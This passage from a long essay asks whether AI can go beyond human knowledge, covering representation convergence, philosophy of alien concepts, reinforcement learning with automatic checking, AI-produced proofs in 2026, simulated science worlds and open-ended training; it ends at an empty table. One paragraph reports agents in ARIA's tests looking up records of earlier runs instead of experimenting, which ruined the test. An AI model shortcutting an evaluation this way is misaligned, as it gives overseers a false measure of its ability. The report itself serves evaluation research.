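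A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that even human cultures and academic fields categorise the world differently, although human brains are nearly identical. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. But English speakers learn the distinction in a minute, so such differences are a weak reason to expect concepts that people could never share. AlphaZero's training runs also overlapped only in part, matching on the value of a rook but differing on the Berlin Defence.

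Under the hypothesis, a superintelligence could have many concepts that people lack, but a system that learned about the physical world from scratch would still end up with something close to "tree" and "temperature". The hypothesis would also weaken the case for avoiding human data, because a system loses little by starting with the concepts in human text if any good learner would reach them anyway.

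In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues similarly argue that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compare this model to Plato's ideal forms. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. The two models organise the world alike if the photographs that the vision model places nearest to a picture of a beagle go with the captions that the language model places nearest to "a beagle on a lawn". Huh and colleagues found that larger models agreed more, although the best score between vision and language was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

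Later tests have had mixed results. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brain activity, on the grounds that whatever brings models closer to reality should also bring them closer to brains. Its review of brain-scanning studies supports the hypothesis.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that chance inflates the measured similarity of larger networks, because they produce longer lists of numbers. One can estimate this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, then measuring again. With this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared, but models still placed many of the same inputs close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that better performance is linked to greater similarity only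 on a nearest-neighbour measure. So two models may both place beagles near spaniels but differ in how they place dogs relative to distant concepts such as democracy.

There are also philosophical doubts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge to reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe it as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what gives a mental state its content. Suppose something in an animal's brain becomes active when it sees a cow, but also when it sees a horse on a dark night. The activity might represent cows and sometimes misfire, or it might correctly represent cows-or-dimly-lit-horses. Correlations fit both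 descriptions, so they cannot show that two networks share a concept. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task, as Schut and colleagues did when they tested whether a concept helped a student play.

Even perfect agreement among these models would be weak evidence about a learner that had no human data, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Comparing language models with brains has the same flaw, because human brains produced the text. AlphaZero is a better test case, but people designed chess, and its rules are so strict that any strong player has to learn the value of a queen. To test the hypotheses properly, someone would have to train a capable system on raw physical experience, with no human text or pictures, and then examine its internal representations.

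### Could there be concepts that nobody could learn?

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind could have concepts that people are unable to learn. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense. He considers the claim that some creatures have a language full of true sentences that we could never translate, and asks what "true" means in that claim. His account of truth, which he takes from the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white," where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that without a translation, we would not understand what would make the creatures' sentences true, and would have little reason to think that they were speaking at all.

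Davidson thinks partly alien concepts are no easier to identify. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back, he may have misjudged the mast's position or may use the word differently. An interpreter can decide only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. Even with that assumption, no sharp line separates a different concept from a different opinion.

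Davidson's argument implies that people could never recognise a superintelligence whose concepts were all beyond them. If they could tell that it was thinking and talking, they would already share most of its beliefs, and it could use those shared beliefs to explain its unfamiliar ideas. The grandmasters' experience fits this argument, because they needed to know a great deal of ordinary chess to appreciate AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. AlphaZero itself does not fit it, because Davidson tied thought closely to language and would probably have denied that a list of weights in a program that cannot speak is a concept.

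Thomas Nagel defended the opposite view. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he argued that a person could know everything about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive by sonar. He concluded that there are facts that human beings could never represent. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he answered Davidson with a thought experiment about people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If everyone were like this, a nine-year-old Davidson could argue that nine-year-olds can understand everything that is true, and he would be wrong. Nagel thought we could be in the same position compared with some higher kind of mind.

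Nagel would therefore expect that a superintelligence could know truths people can never grasp. He also treated objectivity as a matter of degree. Physics depends less on human senses than a description of a sunset does, but nobody reaches a completely objective "view from nowhere". A system that learned from scratch would still have a perspective, shaped by its sensors, environment and goals. If it had experiences, people might never know what they were like.

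Paul Humphreys, who was more concerned with scientific practice, described in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) how telescopes extended human senses and computers then extended human reasoning, so that science no longer has to fit human abilities. He later called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes knowing them impossible. A large climate simulation is opaque in this sense, because nobody could check every calculation in a lifetime. His account suggests that a superintelligence would produce working science that people use without being able to follow it. They would have to judge it by its record, somewhat as they judge an instrument, and this affects whether they could oversee the superintelligence.

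People can understand the result of a process they can't follow. No grandmaster could retrace all of AlphaZero's training, but one saw why the bishop should provoke the pawn. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks people can similarly create and understand any explanation, using notes and computers if they lack speed or memory. On this view, a superintelligence might think a million times faster than people, but it could never have an explanation that they were unable in principle to understand.

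A person can carry out a computation without understanding it, though. AlphaZero's network performs roughly one and a half billion multiplications to evaluate a single position. Someone doing them by hand, at one per second, would finish in a little under 50 years and have AlphaZero's evaluation of the position, but no idea of the reason for it. Deutsch could fairly reply that the arithmetic is not an explanation, and that the real explanation might be short.

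Sometimes there may be no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess ending with up to seven pieces on the board. In one, the quickest forced checkmate takes 549 moves, and strong players can see no plan in long stretches of it. A superintelligence might not see one either, and could play the ending perfectly by looking up the moves without having any concept to teach.

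## How far beyond human knowledge have language models gone?

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, while the chess models that outplayed the players they learned from were trained only on human games. Developers of today's strongest language models combine the two approaches by first training a model to predict human text, then letting it improve by trial and error on tasks a computer can mark.

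### Training with automatic marking

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually clean example in *DeepSeek-R1*. Developers normally showed a pretrained model many worked solutions before they started reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left this stage out for an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so whatever the model learned after pretraining came from trial and error. Training repeated four steps:

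1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first.
2. A program marked each answer and rewarded the correct ones. The model also earned reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended.
3. The program calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the group as a whole.
4. Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Yang and colleagues give the formula for the third step:

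```
advantage  =  (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A network with random settings would get all 16 wrong on practically every question, so DeepSeek needed a model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

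On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had shown it examples of these behaviors or directly rewarded them. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through a solution, which made its reasoning harder to read.

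Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a success for data that a system generates itself. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretrained model already reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning, which then made this behavior more common and more useful.

AlphaProof relied even more on its own attempts. It worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Lean shows what remains to be proved, and a network suggests the next step. Lean then either rejects the step or shows what is left to prove. A tree search like AlphaGo Zero's explores different sequences of steps, and when one completes a proof, the network learns from it.

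AlphaProof's network was first trained on mathematical text and code, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. To give it practice problems, another language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into tens of millions of formal ones. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because it tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. By Silver and Sutton's figures, people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from.

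At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind program solved a fourth problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with contestants favours the programs, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof also spent up to three days on a problem, practising on variations of it, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

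### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

A higher score could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that the model now reliably solves problems it previously solved only now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then:

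```
pass@k  =  1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model's score on a test is its average success rate across the problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves an easy problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 2%. Afterwards, it solves an easy problem on 90% of attempts but a hard one on 0.05%.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Score before training | Score after training |
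|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 56% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's score when it gets a single attempt, but made its score much worse when it gets 256. This can happen because training easily misses rare successes. If the model has a 2% chance of answering a hard question correctly on each attempt, there is a 72% chance that all 16 of its answers are wrong, and then it learns nothing from that question. Meanwhile, the easy questions keep strengthening whatever approach works on them, which may crowd out the approach the hard questions need.

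Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 when given many attempts, while the original model solved the same 19 and four more.

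They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of solutions it finds. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Lucky guesses are a weakness of this test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the model's reasoning. They looked at the 25 hardest problems that the original model could solve in a set of school arithmetic questions, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Luck explains little of the result on the arithmetic questions, but it could matter more on the AIME.

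*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides stranger evidence for the same view. The researchers trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a set of competition problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21 points must have come from abilities the model already had. But models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many early experiments used Qwen models, so some of their results may apply mainly to Qwen.

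Other researchers replied that the training in these experiments was too short or the tasks too familiar. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many kinds of logic puzzle. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. On many mathematics problems, however, the team saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The model improved most on the tasks it had been worst at before training.

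For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the skill they tested could not have been in the pretraining text. An operation might reverse a word, for example, or double each letter. They taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to handle longer combinations than it had practised. It did not learn this from reinforcement learning on single operations, or from imitating correct solutions to the two-operation problems.

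Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) help to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. Training on problems it could already solve made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new ones, and problems far beyond its ability produced no successes to learn from. A model could transfer a skill to a new kind of setting only if its pretraining had included at least a little data from that setting.

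Judging by the evidence available in late 2026, reinforcement learning can add abilities to a language model, but it builds them from parts the model already has. Much of the training that researchers tested in 2025 added few new abilities. It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning adds to the largest models, because their developers rarely release the versions from before that training.

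The dispute also matters less for long pieces of work than for contest problems. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle even an untrained model could write any proof by accident. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 28,500 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 1%. If training raises its accuracy to 99.5% per step, it will succeed on 37% of attempts. The model can then prove something it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

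### New mathematics in autumn 2026

Models first trained on human text have since proved theorems that no person had been able to prove. One of these results answers the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear transformation keeps the points of at least one line on that line, though it may move them along it. Mathematicians use this fact to break complicated transformations into simple pieces.

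For decades, mathematicians asked a question about Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has ordinary lengths and angles. They wanted to know whether every transformation that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor must keep some smaller part of the space in place, apart from the single point at zero. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper that constructs a transformation with no such part. The company credits it to an internal research version of its model Claude. Anthropic's researchers checked the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the accompanying Lean proof, confirmed that it concerned Hilbert space rather than some easier setting, and ran it through three separate proof checkers (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

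The Riemann hypothesis is much more famous. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number below which the primes are counted. For a trillion, that square root is a million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a wider family of functions.

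Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Even so, volunteers checked it in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that the code might exploit a flaw in Lean itself.

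OpenAI's systems settled two questions about how quickly computers can do everyday tasks. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The usual algorithm, in use since the 1960s, takes about n × log n steps for a signal with n measurements. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a very slightly faster method that OpenAI published in October. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), the company proved in November that the minimum is about n × √(log n) in the standard model of such calculations. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The formula leaves out a constant factor that may be large, so a phone will not necessarily do the job four times faster.

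The other result concerns linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources, such as how a bakery should divide flour and oven time between bread and cakes. The efficient algorithms people had found could take more steps if the quantities had more digits, even when the number of products stayed the same. OpenAI's system found an efficient algorithm without this drawback. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who studies optimisation, called the question of whether such an algorithm exists one of the field's two big open problems. OpenAI solved the other at the same time.

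So a system that starts from human writing can produce knowledge that no person had. Silver and Sutton's stronger claim about human data is therefore wrong if it means that a human starting point permanently limits a system to human knowledge. These proofs do not refute their case for experience, because developers also train such models with a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed little about how they trained the models that produced the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much each stage of training contributed.

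### Were the ideas new?

Many of the ideas that mathematicians have been able to trace in these proofs come from human mathematics. The results about fluids are the clearest case. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI to prove that several equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medalist, wrote on Mastodon that the two mathematicians had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the larger flow amplifies each set until the ripples dominate.

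By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had removed the outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) calls the strategy for one of the equations an expected route. A computer finds a flow that almost solves the equation and breaks down, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also draws on a great deal of existing work. After a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern research in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other fields. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's judgement that the argument relies on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

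But the proof may also contain new ideas. Alpöge's plan was to adapt an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s had found a new proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude proposed to get the same effect by applying a known construction, called a theta lift, many times in a chain. For a calculation that involves numbers up to X, it suggested about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge considered this astonishing, and apparently nobody had thought of using theta lifts that way before.

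The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an earlier result by Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic explained that the work drew on decades of previous research and did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Its own mathematicians could study the paper and write a short summary for experts, but nobody has yet done the same for the full proof.

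The origins of the other results are harder to trace. Mathematicians had already built transformations with no invariant part on spaces more general than Hilbert space, so the counterexample had precedents. These do not show how much of its construction is new. The October results are worse documented. OpenAI released more than 370 of them at once, and Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that the company did not properly attribute their ideas. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Without this explanation, specialists have to read hundreds of papers to find out whether a system did more than apply known methods quickly and accurately.

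People also guided some of these results much more than others. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge chose the problem and the analogy with Stepanov, and Claude contributed steps he admits he does not fully understand. The proof is therefore a poor test of what a model could do without someone to point it in a promising direction.

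Even so, these discoveries shouldn't be dismissed for using familiar ideas. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, noted that OpenAI's model used highly non-trivial human mathematics when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. He added that no human should get the credit for the solution itself, according to Quanta Magazine. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too. If new combinations of known ideas can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a system could go far beyond human knowledge without inventing many new concepts.

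### Can anyone understand the proofs?

Most experts who have looked at Alpöge's outline of the Riemann proof cannot follow it. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to Torres, Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the proof's ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities are fully confident that the proof is correct, but they too are waiting for someone to explain it. Alpöge expects much shorter versions of the proof soon.

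Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. The breakdown of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has a proof written for human readers. The result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, has a readable paper that still needs a proper rewrite. The Riemann proof exists only as code.

A written explanation can also mislead readers about what a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the formal version in Lean and found that the two did not correspond. The formal proof can be correct even when the text beside it explains something else.

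Mathematicians care about this because an explanation is often more useful than the answer. Tao wrote in early September, shortly before the first of these proofs appeared, that knowing exactly when fluid equations break down would hardly change weather forecasts. The problem was valuable because working on it produced new methods. He worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further progress, much as a leaked answer spoils a puzzle. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the related fear that AI will leave mathematics "solved" in the way some people say chess and Go are.

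### Discovering laws by experiment

A proof may require only what is already written down, but scientists often have to find out how something unfamiliar behaves. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a system called Albert to test whether language models can do this. Albert's makers, Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha, placed models in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect (*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes*, 2026). Each world had about five hidden rules, which differed from those on Earth so that a model could not simply remember them.

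Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model, according to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). An "Explorer" makes initial observations with the world's three to six instruments. A "Theorist" then proposes several hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" picks one, and a "Technician" runs it. The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat these steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the records get too long, a "Chronicler" summarises them.

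| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

ARIA found that GPT-5.5 worked out all the rules of an invented chemistry. These rules were not in any text it had read, so it had to discover them from its own experiments. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were rules that no model found, but scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

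However, two features of the scoring inflate the models' results. First, ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only its best run. A model with a one-in-five chance of finding every rule in a single run would have a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Second, ARIA did not subtract marks for wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would get full marks, even though a scientist would need to know which five to believe. On the other hand, a model got no credit for a rule it had only partly worked out.

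In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. This was a sensible way to learn the rules, but it ruined the test, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. It has also kept the details of the worlds secret so that they cannot end up in the training data of future models.

In a second experiment, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material, with a penalty for every test it ran. ARIA let the models write their own programs and save advice for later runs. Neither made much consistent difference, and some models wasted hours debugging their own code.

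These scores date from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The closest later evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The difference suggests that the model had more trouble remembering what it had already worked out than working out the rules.

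Games, though, are designed so that players can discover the rules, and nature is not. Melchior, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026) have built a harder kind of test, DiscoverPhysics, with 22 simulated worlds that follow altered laws of motion. In one kind of world, gravity weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate. If doubling the distance cut the force by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4, for example, a model that relied on textbook physics would predict the wrong orbits. Other worlds contain invisible matter or forces that change over time. The model proposes several rounds of experiments and then has to state the law.

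### Fields without a quick check

All of these worlds run on a computer, which returns the result of an experiment almost at once. Mathematics has a similar advantage now that proofs can be written as code. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Lean checked 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in roughly a day, without anyone needing to understand them.

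Models have done much worse when no program could mark their work. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, kept going with approaches that had failed, and responded unimaginatively when their experiments turned out to be badly designed. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these mistakes. Two papers are a tiny sample, and OpenAI has released better models since, but these are failures of judgement that a test with correct answers would not detect.

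Yang and colleagues point out that many important tasks can't be checked exactly, because several results could be good and their quality may depend on what happens much later. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then they are training towards that model's ratings. They could also wait for real consequences, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from millions of marked answers, and a single trial of a new drug can take years. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can go as far beyond human knowledge in medicine or economics as it has in mathematics.

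## What would a training environment have to provide?

A proof checker is an unusually good training environment, but most of what a superintelligence would have to know is not mathematics. To learn about medicine or engineering from its own experience, a system would need to be able to discover what causes what. It would also need new problems for as long as it kept improving, and an environment rich enough that what it learned there would hold in the real world.

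### The chance to intervene

Suppose doctors test a large group of patients for a stomach bacterium and for an inflamed stomach lining:

| | Inflamed | Not inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium present | 40% | 10% |
| Bacterium absent | 10% | 40% |

The two clearly go together, since 80% of the carriers have an inflamed stomach and only 20% of the other patients do. The bacterium may cause the inflammation, but it is also possible that the inflammation comes first and lets the bacterium settle. Both explanations fit the table exactly. For the top left cell, they give:

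```
bacterium causes inflammation:   P(bacterium) × P(inflammation | bacterium)     =  0.5 × 0.8  =  0.4
inflammation lets bacterium in:  P(inflammation) × P(bacterium | inflammation)  =  0.5 × 0.8  =  0.4
```

The other cells work out the same way. Testing another million patients would make the percentages more precise without favouring either explanation.

An experiment can separate them. The doctors pick patients at random and give them an antibiotic that kills the bacterium and does nothing else. If the bacterium causes the inflammation, the share of treated patients with an inflamed stomach should fall from 50% to 20%. The share will stay at 50% if the inflammation comes first, or if something else, such as diet, causes both. To tell these two cases apart, the doctors could treat the inflammation and see whether the bacterium becomes rarer.

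Statisticians write P(inflammation | bacterium) for the chance of inflammation in someone who carries the bacterium, and P(inflammation | do(bacterium)) for the chance in someone deliberately infected with it. The first is 80% under both explanations, while the second is 80% if the bacterium causes the inflammation and 50% if it doesn't. In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that a superintelligence needs the second kind of estimate, because a system that knows only which events usually follow which can't work out the effects of its own actions.

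Richer observations sometimes help. If doctors followed patients for years and found that the bacterium always appeared before the inflammation, they could rule out the inflammation as what let it in. But one event can precede another without causing it, as when a barometer falls before a storm.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) go further in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, claiming that a program that only manipulates symbols and never acts could not generalise beyond what it was trained on. This overlooks how many interventions people have already written about. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and developed an inflamed stomach. A language model can read about that, about thousands of clinical trials, and about what happened when programmers changed one line of their code. Without running any experiment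 itself, it can learn from these accounts that the bacterium causes inflammation. This is compatible with Patel's point in *Thoughts on Sutton* that we should judge whether a language model has a world model by what it can do, not by how it learned to do it.

Text can teach a system a lot about cause and effect, including how to design a good experiment. But it only covers interventions that people thought of, could afford and bothered to publish. A reader also can't follow up an odd result with another test, so someone still has to run new experiments.

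### Problems that never run out

Noughts and crosses can occupy a child for an afternoon, but once the child can force a draw every time, there is nothing left to learn from the game. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that a superintelligence needs a process that keeps producing new things to learn, and they define such a process.

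Imagine an observer who watches a system's products arrive one at a time. The products could be aircraft designs, proofs or strategies for a game. Let loss(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets both of these conditions:

```
novelty:        for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with   loss(t, T′)  >  loss(t, T)

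learnability:   whenever t < t′ < T,                                    loss(t′, T)  <  loss(t, T)
```

Novelty means that if the observer stopped studying at any point, some later product would always be even harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict. Suppose someone studies ten chess lessons and then tries to guess the contents of later ones. If her error is 3 for lesson 20 and 6 for lesson 50, the lessons are getting more novel. If her error for lesson 50 falls to 2 once she has studied 40 lessons, they are also learnable.

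A television showing static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that every dot is random, and the static never becomes less predictable after that. If someone keeps switching the television to a new kind of random pattern, each pattern is a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next.

Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse would find each design new but could never learn the principles behind it. An alien with far more knowledge would understand the designs easily but might find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the third observer, a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both new and learnable.

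This matters for choosing an environment because the system in training is the observer that has to keep learning. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want discoveries that people can understand and use. They note that a superintelligence with a better memory might still find its own work open-ended after people could no longer follow it.

Taken literally, the definition is very demanding, because one forgotten lesson breaks the second condition and nobody can check either condition forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand2. XLand2 can generate 25 billion tasks by varying the landscape and the rules of its games, and the training prioritised the tasks from which AdA could learn most. AdA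 kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

An agent can run out of new things to learn even with twenty-five billion tasks, just as a person can master sudoku without solving every possible puzzle. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown both to limited variety in the tasks and to the size of the agent's network.

POET, another of their examples, changes the environments as the agents learn. Each agent has its own terrain to cross. The program makes small random changes to the terrains and sometimes moves an agent from one to another. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not prepare them for, because skills learned on one terrain helped them learn the next. But POET will also run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe.

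Hughes and colleagues want to overcome these limits with language models, which have learned from human writing roughly what people find interesting. They worry that a system free to explore all of mathematics would otherwise get lost in obscure theorems. They therefore want to use the human perspective as a guide on the way to superintelligence, whereas Silver's company wants to do without it.

### Systems that set their own problems

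A system could also write its own problems. The best-known example for language models is Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model plays both teacher and student, and a computer that runs Python code checks the work. The teacher writes a short program and turns it into one of three kinds of puzzle:

- Given the program and an input, work out the output.
- Given the program and an output, find an input that produces it.
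- Given some inputs and outputs, write a program that connects them.

The student then tries the puzzle several times. It earns reward for correct answers, while the teacher's reward depends on how often the student succeeds:

```
teacher's reward  =  1 − (share of attempts solved),   or 0 if no attempt succeeds
```

If the student solves a puzzle on two attempts out of eight, the teacher earns a reward of 0.75. It earns nothing if the student always or never solves the puzzle. The teacher therefore does best with puzzles the student rarely solves, and has to write harder ones as the student improves.

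Zhao and colleagues' model did better overall on mathematics and programming tests than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But the "zero" in the name refers only to practice problems. The model had already been pretrained on human text and code, and people chose Python and the three kinds of puzzle.

The five levels that Yang and colleagues use to sort training methods make this easier to see. In simplified form, they describe what people still have to provide while the system learns:

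| Level | What people provide during training |
|---|---|
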